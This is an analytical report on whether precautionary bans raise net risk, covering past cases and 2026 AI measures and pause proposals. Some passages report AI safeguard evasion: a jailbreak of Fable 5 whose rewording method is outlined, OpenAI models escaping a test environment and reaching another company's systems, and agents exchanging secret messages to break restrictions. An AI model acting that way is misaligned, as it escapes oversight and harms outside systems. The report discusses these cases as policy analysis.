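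The swine flu campaign did the most direct harm of the four. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, caught a new flu strain that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one died. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. A member of the government's advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the flu spread, but the committee never properly discussed the idea. About 40 million people were vaccinated, and the epidemic didn't come. By mid-December officials had received 107 reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease was more common among vaccinated people, and the government stopped the campaign.

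That campaign shows that measures other than bans can also do harm after an alarm. Of the four false positives, only food irradiation resembles a ban. In 1968 the United States withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon because animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring, and regulators approved no new uses until the 1980s. Later reviews found irradiated food safe to eat. Irradiation kills germs, so the delay may have caused some food poisoning, but nobody has good estimates. Hansen and Tickner think the effect on consumers was small because better hygiene could do the same job. They also argue that governments can quickly catch over-regulation, but this is hard to reconcile with the delay of more than ten years in one of their own examples.

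The original study set a strict standard for calling an alarm false. In a reply, *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objects that Hansen and colleagues labelled many highly uncertain risks as real, for example by treating the lack of a known safe dose as a sign of real danger and regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. Love Canal is on their list of real risks, although later health studies there gave mixed results. It is also very hard to show that a chemical does not cause cancer. The World Health Organization's cancer agency had put only one substance in its category for those that probably don't.

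The number of false alarms therefore depends on the 32 unsettled cases. The other 32 are 28 real risks and 4 false positives. If every unsettled danger turns out to be real, 4 of the 64 alarms were false, or about 6 percent. If none does, 36 were false, or about 56 percent. The study rules out the claim that nearly all famous scares are baseless, but it can't show that false alarms are rare.

Even with an exact figure for regulatory false positives, we wouldn't know how often bans raise net risk. A ban can respond to a real danger and still do more harm than good, as Germany's reactor closures did, or respond to an imaginary danger and do little harm if the substitute is just as safe. The MMR scare led to measles outbreaks, but it doesn't count as a regulatory false positive because the British government stood by the vaccine.

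### Were the new dangers real?

A second review came closer to the question of net risk. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2008), in *The precautionary principle and risk‐risk tradeoffs*, collected cases that writers had described as risk tradeoffs. For each case, they asked why the government had acted, why the new danger arose, how the government could have avoided it, and whether the case was a good example of a tradeoff. They concluded that only a few were good examples. In some cases the new danger had never appeared, and in many others a safer alternative had been available when the government decided.

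The reviewers rejected the case of asbestos brakes, for example, because there was too little evidence that the substitutes caused more road deaths. Lofstedt and Schlag (2016) describe this objection in *Risk-risk tradeoffs*, along with a similar one about toxic waste sites. Writers had warned that workers might die in accidents while cleaning up the sites, and the reviewers called the danger hypothetical because there were no statistics on such deaths.

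Graham and Wiener replied in 2008 that the reviewers had chosen and classified their cases badly, and that the data showed many tradeoffs worth regulators' attention. On the brakes, they complained that the review ignored the longer discussions in their own book and in the court's decision. They also objected to dismissing a tradeoff because a better alternative existed. Climate change is a real risk, they argued, even though cleaner energy could prevent it. The better alternatives might have side effects too. The reviewers had suggested replacing MTBE with ethanol without considering that farmers might clear forests to grow corn for it.

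The two sides were partly answering different questions. Both had a point about the brakes, since the court had faulted the EPA for not checking the danger but had not found that the danger was real. The reviewers' finding that many tradeoffs were avoidable helps a government that is still deciding, but not people whose government failed to avoid one. A study cited in the review describes ovarian failure caused by a solvent containing 2-bromopropane, which a South Korean electronics factory had adopted in place of a CFC. Safer cleaning methods existed, including water-based ones.

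Lofstedt and Schlag give a British example that fits the fear theory unusually well. After the "mad cow disease" scandal, officials in England worried that surgical instruments might spread the human form of the disease between patients, so they banned reusable instruments for removing tonsils and replaced them with disposable ones. The new instruments led to several hundred cases of excess bleeding, and one patient died. The risk of infection was only theoretical, and officials lifted the ban in less than a year. They could reverse it quickly because the harm appeared within days of surgery and hospitals could easily go back to the old instruments.

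Ground-level ozone damages the lungs, but like the ozone layer it also blocks some ultraviolet light. Industry groups therefore argued that the EPA's stricter limit on it might cause more skin cancers and cataracts. According to Rascoff and Revesz, an American court ordered the EPA to consider this, and in 2001 the agency proposed to keep the limit because it judged the extra harm negligible compared with the benefits. Two economists complained that the agency had given too little weight to the scientific evidence.

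### Counting only the bad side effects

Rules can also have good side effects, and Rascoff and Revesz argue that tradeoff analysis leaves them out. Their main example is the limit on carbon monoxide from car exhausts. The limit was meant to clean up the air, but it also greatly reduced accidental deaths and suicides from carbon monoxide poisoning, because exhaust became less deadly in closed spaces.

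Leaded petrol is an even stronger example of their point. Someone who studied only the dangers of catalytic converters in 1975 might have found a few but would have missed that the converters were about to help remove lead from petrol.

Graham and Wiener acknowledged that rules can have accidental benefits but argued that these should be rarer than the new dangers rules create. An organized group can push a risk onto people who have no voice in the decision, and no similar pressure produces accidental benefits. An official who noticed that a rule would help some other group might also ask that group for political support in return, or narrow the rule so that the group would not benefit for free.

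Rascoff and Revesz find this unconvincing. Officials have little reason to spend time removing a side benefit that is no burden to them, and often they couldn't remove it, because a power station that burns less coal emits less of several pollutants at once. Groups that want a rule should prefer one with side benefits, since it will attract more allies. The argument about people without a voice also applies only when a risk moves from one group to another, as it does in two of Graham and Wiener's four kinds of tradeoff.

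They trace the neglect to the history of tradeoff analysis, which became popular in the United States during the Reagan administration and again after Republicans won the 1994 congressional elections, when many politicians wanted fewer rules. Some laws also forbade agencies to weigh costs, and counting the new health risks a rule might create was a way around that.

Lofstedt and Schlag agree that most of the research has concentrated on side harms, but point out that Wiener and others have repeatedly called for counting side benefits as well. They also think the emphasis on harm is defensible because regulators tend to emphasize benefits. When Sweden's government proposed stricter controls on chemicals in 2013, its assessment described the benefits to health and innovation and didn't consider any risk tradeoffs. A senior Swedish official told Lofstedt that he found the idea of tradeoffs logical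 but would do everything he could to pass a bill his minister wanted, "whether it is completely sensible or not."

If officials overstate the benefits of their rules and critics overstate the harms, the errors may not cancel out. A fair estimate has to trace a rule's indirect benefits as well as its indirect harms. Jarvis and colleagues did this for Germany by testing whether the nuclear phase-out had sped up the growth of wind and solar power.

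### An argument that fits every reform

In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), which Rascoff and Revesz cite, the economist Albert Hirschman showed that opponents of reform have used the same three arguments for two centuries. One is perversity, the claim that a reform will worsen the problem it is meant to solve. Critics said this about the French Revolution, giving more people the vote and welfare payments to the poor. The others are futility, the claim that the reform will change nothing, and jeopardy, the claim that it will endanger an earlier achievement.

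The claim that a ban will cause more deaths than it prevents is a perversity argument, and it appeals to people for reasons that have little to do with evidence. It lets opponents reject a reform while sharing the reformer's goal, and it makes them seem cleverer than the people who wanted to help. We should therefore expect to hear it about good bans as well as bad ones, so hearing it tells us little about whether a particular ban is good.

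The argument that a ban will backfire can still be true, and Hirschman accepted that reforms sometimes have perverse effects. The evidence on Germany's reactor closures is convincing because economists measured what replaced the nuclear power and estimated how many people died as a result. The claim that the American DDT ban killed millions is the same kind of argument, but it lacks those measurements.

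### Why nobody knows the base rate

The cases people remember are not enough to estimate the share of all bans that raised net risk. Suppose 50 of 1,000 bans backfired, and writers made case studies of 40 percent of the failures but only 2 percent of the successes, because successful bans are less interesting. The literature would then contain 20 failures and 19 successes, and a careful reader would conclude that about half of all bans backfire, when the true figure was 5 percent.

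Selection can also work the other way, because some failures are almost invisible. The deaths from Germany's reactor closures and Japan's suspension of its HPV vaccine recommendation are known only as estimates from researchers' models. Researchers rarely model smaller bans, so an unknown number of them may have done harm that nobody noticed.

The organizations that collect cases also choose them for a purpose. The European Environment Agency's first collection, in 2001, contained only cases in which governments had ignored warnings for too long. Its editors invited industry to suggest examples of needless precaution but received none they thought suitable. The critics chose the opposite kind of case for their books.

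To find how often bans backfire, researchers would have to take a random sample from a complete list of bans, such as every product that one country prohibited over thirty years, and estimate the net effect of each ban by the same method. Neither of the reviews by Hansen and colleagues did this, because both started from cases that someone had already complained about. The reviews do show, through careful examination, that many alleged false alarms and tradeoffs aren't real, but the British tonsil instruments and the German reactors show that some are. A government considering a ban will learn more by studying the likely substitute than from any average of past bans.

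## AI incidents, public alarm and measures that worked as bans

Governments have already taken a few measures against AI that worked as bans. In June 2026 an American order led one company to switch off its two most capable models for every user. Italy's privacy regulator forced ChatGPT out of the country for four weeks in 2023, and Illinois restricted AI therapy in 2025. These measures were short or narrow, so they provide little evidence of what a lasting ban on advanced AI would do. They can still be used to test whether fear of a vivid danger leads to a harmful ban, as the earlier cases suggest.

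### Incidents that drew attention

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that state-backed hackers had used its coding agent to spy on about thirty organizations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, whose safeguards it had weakened, had got out of a test environment that it believed was sealed off. The models obtained login credentials, found a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

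Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, attribute the incident to people's failure to contain the models. They reject many journalists' claim that the models had gone rogue, because the testers had told the models to find ways through a computer system and had failed to enforce any limits.

Salience can't explain all of the alarm about AI and hacking in 2026, because the danger was growing too. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that in eighteen months the best public models went from almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it.

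It is harder to say what the public learned when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, reported that public attention to AI risk then surged. An insider's warning is evidence about the risk if the insider knows something that outsiders don't, but Coxon's resignation did not itself make extinction more likely.

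### Is the public more afraid than the specialists?

More Americans are negative than positive about AI in all five surveys that Roser (2026) compares in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. In one, by the Pew Research Center, 52 percent were more concerned than excited, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent chose a middle answer. Pew's 2025 figures were 50 and 10 percent, so opinion on that question had barely moved. Other polls suggest a faster change. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans considered the risks very serious.

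AI experts are less worried than the public on average. In a Pew report from April 2025, 15 percent of about 1,000 AI experts surveyed were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 51 percent of the public. The gap may partly reflect who was surveyed, because the experts had written papers or spoken at AI conferences, and people who fear a technology seldom choose a career in it.

Specialists in catastrophic risk express very different views. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. These specialists are also a self-selected group, since worry often drew them to the subject.

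The public can't easily be placed between these two groups, because pollsters rarely ask for a probability. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent were concerned about a possible threat to human survival. People who put the chance at 1 in 1,000 or at 1 in 2 could both give that answer, so it can't reveal probability neglect. Americans in the poll worried much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity.

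The evidence is clearer on what people want done, and they want marginal measures rather than zero risk. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), eight in ten wanted AI kept under human control. The second link, in which alarm becomes a demand for zero risk, is missing from general opinion on AI, although a disaster could change that.

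### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in software and write working attacks with little human help. Anthropic judged the model too dangerous for general release. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organizations access so they could repair their software before hackers found the same flaws. In early June it added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to the project.

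On June 9 Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5, to Glasswing partners, and released Fable 5, the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, to the public. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what followed, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the later dates.

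| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the jailbreak |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic switches both off for everyone |
| June 26 | The department lets named US organizations use Mythos 5 |
| June 30 | The department lifts the controls on both models |
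| July 1 | Fable 5 returns to the public |

### How a rule about foreigners shut out Americans

Officials used export controls, the rules on which goods and technology may leave the country. These rules also count giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order covered foreign customers in Ohio and foreign engineers in Anthropic's offices.

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and took effect at once. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that customers sign up with an email address and can disguise their location with cheap software. By 10 p.m. Anthropic had taken both models offline.

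The government may have expected this. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted to stop the release for everyone and used export law because it was the tool they had. Comments from an official in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) support this reading. The official said that the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems. But Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a total shutdown may also have served Anthropic politically. Whoever intended the shutdown, the rule had the effect of a ban, and Froman calls it one in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*.

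The law made a smaller step difficult. Congress had never given the Commerce Department a power designed for unsafe AI releases, so the department stretched a law about shipments. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 the department had advised that using software remotely was not an export. One of the provisions the department cited in June concerns military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, yet the order covered every foreigner, including Canadians, and a customer with employees in Canada sued.

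### Why the government acted

Officials and their critics give at least three explanations, and more than one may be true.

The government's main public reason for the export controls is a jailbreak. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials believed that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the stronger model's full hacking abilities. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, claimed that Anthropic had refused to fix it. A source close to the company denied this and said the first call included no details, only a demand to withdraw Fable within 90 minutes.

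*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported suspicions that a group linked to China had used Mythos. Officials also distrusted a South Korean telecommunications company on the Glasswing list. Press reports named SK Telecom, which denied any link to China. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and defence, was reportedly pushing for emergency controls even before Fable came out.

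Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the government had labelled the company a supply chain risk. Sacks denied that this dispute was connected to the June order.

The order's scope helps somewhat in choosing between these explanations. Mythos 5 went only to vetted partners and already had fewer safeguards, so a jailbreak that got around Fable's safeguards was no reason to withdraw it, but worry about foreign partners was. Two weeks later the department reopened Mythos to trusted US organizations and kept Fable closed, which makes sense if the jailbreak was also a real concern.

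The government's case is stronger than many critics allow. Anthropic itself had warned that models of this class were too dangerous to release without safeguards. If the jailbreak had given that ability to the public, waiting for a long review would have been reckless. Officials tried persuasion first, and one told Politico that export controls were "a last resort", according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. They also reversed the order in under three weeks, whereas Japan took almost nine years to restore its HPV vaccine recommendation.

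This case depends mostly on what the jailbreak could do. Anthropic tested the same requests on weaker models and found that several could identify the same flaws. All the models it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, a security expert who advises the Commerce Department, read the Amazon research and reached a similar view in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers had asked the model to review code for security problems, and it refused. They then asked it to fix the code, and turned its answers into test scripts by hand. SC Media reported that more than 100 security leaders signed a letter arguing that other models had similar abilities.

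Moussouris got the paper from Anthropic, and the government may have unpublished evidence. But nobody has publicly shown that the jailbreak gave users anything they couldn't get elsewhere. If it didn't, the order did little to reduce the risk it targeted.

The decision also does badly on most signs of a reasoned ban. The letter named no specific concern, and the department published no threshold that would have changed its decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that he also confirmed other departments had not reviewed the order and said the law didn't require them to. The record on consistency is mixed. The department left OpenAI's GPT-5.5 alone although it could find the same flaws, but later in June the government asked OpenAI to limit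 the release of its next model.

The dispute ended with a marginal measure. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, and promised the government earlier access to future models. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model worse at defence. Even so, users regained most of what they had lost.

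### Who lost protection

The order most clearly harmed people who were using the models to repair software. It was meant to protect national security, but it also took Mythos 5 away from parts of the NSA, one of the agencies responsible for that security, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). The agency may have kept earlier versions.

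Allies lost more than US organizations did, and for longer. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the European Union access after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it days later. The partial reopening of June 26 covered only US organizations. Banks and power grids in allied countries run much of the same software as American ones, and their weaknesses can spread. The law professor Peter Swire made this point to Scientific American, arguing that the United States damages its own security when its allies' infrastructure is weak.

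Independent testers, the people most likely to find the next jailbreak, also need access to models. In September Anthropic reportedly declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before its release, though American testers could, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. No one has shown that the June order caused this. The institute did get a pre-release version of the next model, Mythos 5.2, and describes its tests in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

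Foreign users who no longer trust American access may turn to models they can download and keep, most of them Chinese. In July 2026 British and American government testers examined one of these, Kimi K3. It was well behind the best American models at writing attacks, but its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting them. Users who switched would therefore have a less powerful tool with less protection against misuse. The number who switched because of an 18-day outage is unknown.

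### Has anyone measured the net effect?

No one has estimated the order's net effect on the number of attacks. A proper estimate would need the number of attacks that the order prevented and the number that it allowed by slowing the defenders, and neither figure exists.

The closest research measures what defenders gain from access. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares 13 Glasswing firms with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms had barred from its models. After the launch, the number of software flaws the Glasswing firms disclosed more than doubled relative to the Chinese firms, an increase of about 36 flaws per firm each month. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, the rise was only about 40 percent, and the data for that comparison end in May.

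Finding flaws protects people only if attackers would otherwise have used them. The share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, because the firms were disclosing many more flaws while the number exploited didn't change. Mosk takes this as a sign that defenders were finding flaws before attackers did, which is plausible, but a sceptic could reply that attackers did as much damage as before.

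A rough calculation shows that the order could have raised or lowered net risk. Thirteen firms each finding 36 extra flaws a month would find about 470 a month, or 280 in 18 days. If the shutdown left all 280 undiscovered for that time, and attackers found and used 1 in 1,000 of them, the order would have allowed an expected 0.28 attacks. It would then have lowered net risk only if the jailbreak had more than a 28 percent chance of leading to one similar attack.

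Anthropic, however, reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, most of them not yet disclosed. At that rate, they would find about 6,000 in 18 days, and the order would have had to prevent six attacks to break even.

The order may also have done almost no harm. It didn't cover Mythos Preview, the older model that Mosk studied, so some defenders may have gone back to it. Disclosures by Glasswing firms in June were more than four times their 2025 average, although monthly totals are too coarse to reveal an outage that began on the 12th. Critics who call the order an own goal and officials who call it prudent are both guessing how much harm it did.

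### Italy blocks ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected that the company had no legal basis for training on so much of that data, that a breach had exposed some users' conversations and payment details, and that nothing kept young children off the service. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it on April 28 after adding an age check, clearer privacy information and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

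In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to track the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban, then recovered. Google searches for tools to get around internet blocks rose at the same time, as did the use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location.

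Programmers may have recovered because they got back into ChatGPT or went back to working without it. The later version of the study, with more than 36,000 users, makes the loss less certain. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks.

The lost code was an economic cost, while the countervailing risk was to privacy. People who reached ChatGPT through a disguised connection still gave it personal data, and they now had to trust the operator of that connection as well. Evasion therefore reduced the benefit of the block and may have left a few people more exposed than before. Neither version of the study measured these effects on privacy.

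The case fits the fear theory poorly, even though ChatGPT was new and much in the news, and a well-known open letter had called for a pause on advanced AI a week before the ban. The regulator cited specific legal faults and listed what OpenAI had to change. It used the ban to obtain marginal measures and got them within a month.

### AI therapy in Illinois

In August 2025 Illinois barred companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it. Therapists may still use AI for paperwork and, with a client's consent, for tasks such as transcribing sessions. They may not let it talk to clients as a therapist or make treatment decisions on its own. Violations carry fines of up to $10,000 each.

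There was reason for worry, since parents had sued a chatbot company over a teenager's suicide and psychologists had warned regulators about bots that posed as therapists. The state's association of social workers backed the law and also stood to gain from it, because its members compete with the apps.

*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025), by Jared Moore and colleagues, provides evidence on the danger. The researchers gave chatbots messages like those a troubled client might send. In one, a person who had just lost a job asked which bridges in New York were taller than 25 metres. A commercial therapy bot replied with the height of the Brooklyn Bridge.

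Other evidence suggests a benefit. Michael Heinz and colleagues tested Therabot, a treatment chatbot they had built, on 210 adults in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025). Those who used it for four weeks improved more than those on a waiting list, and users with depression saw their symptoms fall by about half on average. But people on a waiting list know they are getting no treatment, which tends to make the treatment look more effective. Staff also monitored the conversations and could step in, whereas a company selling an app may neither test it nor monitor its use.

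What people use instead matters more than either study. Some people who lose a therapy app may find a human therapist, but therapists are expensive and often fully booked. Others will go without or use a general chatbot such as ChatGPT. The law targets services that offer therapy, so it largely leaves general chatbots alone unless their makers sell them as therapists. Slingshot AI withdrew its therapy app, Ash, from Illinois and complained that the state had banned its product while leaving unregulated chatbots free to do harm.

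Slingshot had a commercial reason to complain, but the risk it described is real. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations each week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the law moves even a few more people in crisis from a purpose-built app to a general chatbot, the effect depends on which handles a crisis better, and that varies from app to app. Researchers could learn more by comparing suicide attempts, emergency visits and chatbot use in Illinois with those in neighbouring states before and after the law.

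### Scoring the cases

Public fear did not lead to any of the three measures in the way that protests led to the Love Canal evacuation. The OpenAI breach and Coxon's resignation came after the June order, so they can't have caused it. The alarm that mattered for the order was among officials, and it began with a warning from one company's chief executive.

| Link | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 order | Italy's ChatGPT block | Illinois therapy law |
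|---|---|---|---|
| A danger becomes salient | Yes, among officials | Partly; the breach and the publicity were recent | Partly; lawsuits and warnings about chatbots |
| Alarm becomes a demand for zero risk | Partly; officials demanded a fix although no model fully resists jailbreaks | No; the regulator set conditions | Partly; no AI may act as a therapist, however well tested |
| The government bans although marginal measures were available | Yes; a new filter later settled the matter | Yes, for four weeks | Partly; therapists keep some uses |
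| Substitutes and going without do more harm | Unmeasured | Unmeasured; the loss of output was brief | Unmeasured |

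## Pausing or banning advanced AI: where the risk would go

Measures against AI so far have stopped a few products, either temporarily or in one place. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would stop work on the most capable systems across a country or the world. A pause is a temporary halt to developing or releasing AI above some level of capability, while a ban has no end date. Supporters of both want to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills or disempowers most of humanity. Opponents argue that a halt could raise total risk, because the danger would move to other developers or return later in a worse form.

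### What the proposals would stop

On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, and published the bill on September 23. It would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy "artificial superintelligence" and pause work on advanced systems that fall short of that.

The ban's wording changed between the two dates. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, covered any system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The published bill covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Both versions also cover a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment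 of humanity. The change matters because some testers might judge that current models already match people across a broad range of tasks.

The bill also lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design biological weapons, deceive people or modify the system's own functions. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar presented systems with these characteristics as banned too. Stan instead describes self-modification as a warning sign for regulators to watch. If Casar's account is right, the ban could cover existing models.

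The pause would start at once and cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, a level GPT-4 had probably passed by 2023. It would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, describes as forced dissolution. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking treaties against superintelligence and using export controls to prevent it abroad.

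Sanders had earlier tried to slow AI by limiting its buildings. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he introduced on March 25, would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers, though existing ones could keep running. The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws to:

- require federal approval of AI products before release
- prevent AI from displacing workers and share the industry's wealth
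- protect communities from higher electricity bills and environmental damage

One of those laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium. Most of these conditions have little to do with catastrophe, so the halt could continue long after developers had made their models safe.

The best-known call for a wider prohibition came in October 2025 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The institute called for a halt to developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field. Another supporter, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said the proposal was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures, The Decoder reported. That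 description is fair if developers can find out what would satisfy the condition, but otherwise the proposal works as a ban.

The Future of Life Institute also published a poll in which 64 percent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. In the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, its president, Max Tegmark, claims that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That figure seems to include everyone except the 5 percent who supported unregulated development, and so presumably people with no opinion.

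More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have asked for something milder. By late July 2026, they had signed a petition urging Washington to back an international framework for slowing development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

None of these proposals was law in early December 2026. The data-center bill went to a Senate committee in March, and the Sanders-Casar bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Both will lapse if this Congress doesn't pass them before it ends in January. Democrats will then control both houses, but *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes a public affairs professor who expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation. President Trump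 told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. The sponsors were still promoting their bill on December 1, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

Fear is a visible part of the case for the bill. Sanders said there was "a frightening new story" nearly every day, and his office's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites more than 1,000 OpenAI agents that exchanged secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The incident is vivid, but it is also evidence that a company had lost track of its own systems. The announcement includes no estimate of the probability of catastrophe or of what would happen if other countries kept developing the technology.

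### Would the work move elsewhere?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, opposed the bill on the day its sponsors announced it. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that the world may need a temporary pause, perhaps for several years, and wants an AI agency. But he calls a permanent, unilateral ban too broad and "a guarantee of leaving the US behind". Six days later, in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, he accused the leading labs of knowingly doing something irreversible and dangerous.

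Moving development outside a ban raises risk only if the developers there catch up and are less careful than the ones who stopped. A voluntary pause has an extra problem, because the companies that worry most about safety are the most likely to join. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, an Anthropic report concluded that one lab stopping alone would achieve much less than the pause the company envisioned, which labs in several countries would begin together, with a way to verify that everyone had stopped. The Fudan analysis infers that both the United States and China would have to take part.

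Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. He answered that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument against self-regulation, but it doesn't address what Chinese developers would do.

Export controls better address the risk that development moves abroad, because training an advanced model takes a huge number of chips. The data-center bill would stop exports of AI hardware to any country without comparable laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants slower progress but not a ban, would also stop China from using foreign data centers remotely and would guard models and trade secrets more closely. These controls slow China down but can't prevent it from making its own chips, so a permanent ban would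 depend on them for much longer than a short pause would.

Opponents doubt that a treaty could close the gap. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* notes that five states officially had nuclear weapons when the Non-Proliferation Treaty was ratified and that four more have acquired them since. It credits American protection, not the treaty, with keeping allies from building their own. Still, far more than nine states could have built a bomb, so something limited the spread. The article adds that Chinese hackers have already used a downloadable model to attack Taiwanese government websites. Although a treaty can't recall that model, it could still prevent a much more capable one.

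Restraints on other technologies have held in countries that critics might expect to cheat. In 2019 a Chinese court jailed He Jiankui, who had created the first gene-edited babies. But gene-edited babies offer a government little military or economic advantage, whereas Trump has said that whoever wins AI "wins".

It is also unclear how much less careful the other developers would be. The three companies that Sanders and Casar accuse of letting AI escape and hack into other systems, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, are all American. Government testers found that the safeguards on the Chinese model Kimi K3 failed to stop it from attempting cyberattacks, but weak protection against misuse doesn't show that the model's makers are more likely to lose control of a future system.

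### Would a pause lead to a bigger jump?

A pause could also create risk after it ends. Suppose the computing power that a leading company can use for training doubles every year. Without a pause, the company might train four new models in four years, each with twice the computing power of the last, and engineers could look for problems in each one before starting the next. If the company stops training for four years but keeps buying chips, its next model can use 16 times as much computing power as the one before. Critics of a pause call this accumulated capacity an overhang. They fear that society would have to deal all at once with new abilities that would otherwise have arrived in four steps.

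The size of the jump depends on what companies do while they wait. If they expected a long halt, they would have less reason to buy chips for training, though they would still need chips to serve customers with existing models. Combining the pause with the data-center moratorium would limit the build-up of chips more than the pause alone. Even with both bills, researchers would keep discovering better training methods by experimenting on small models.

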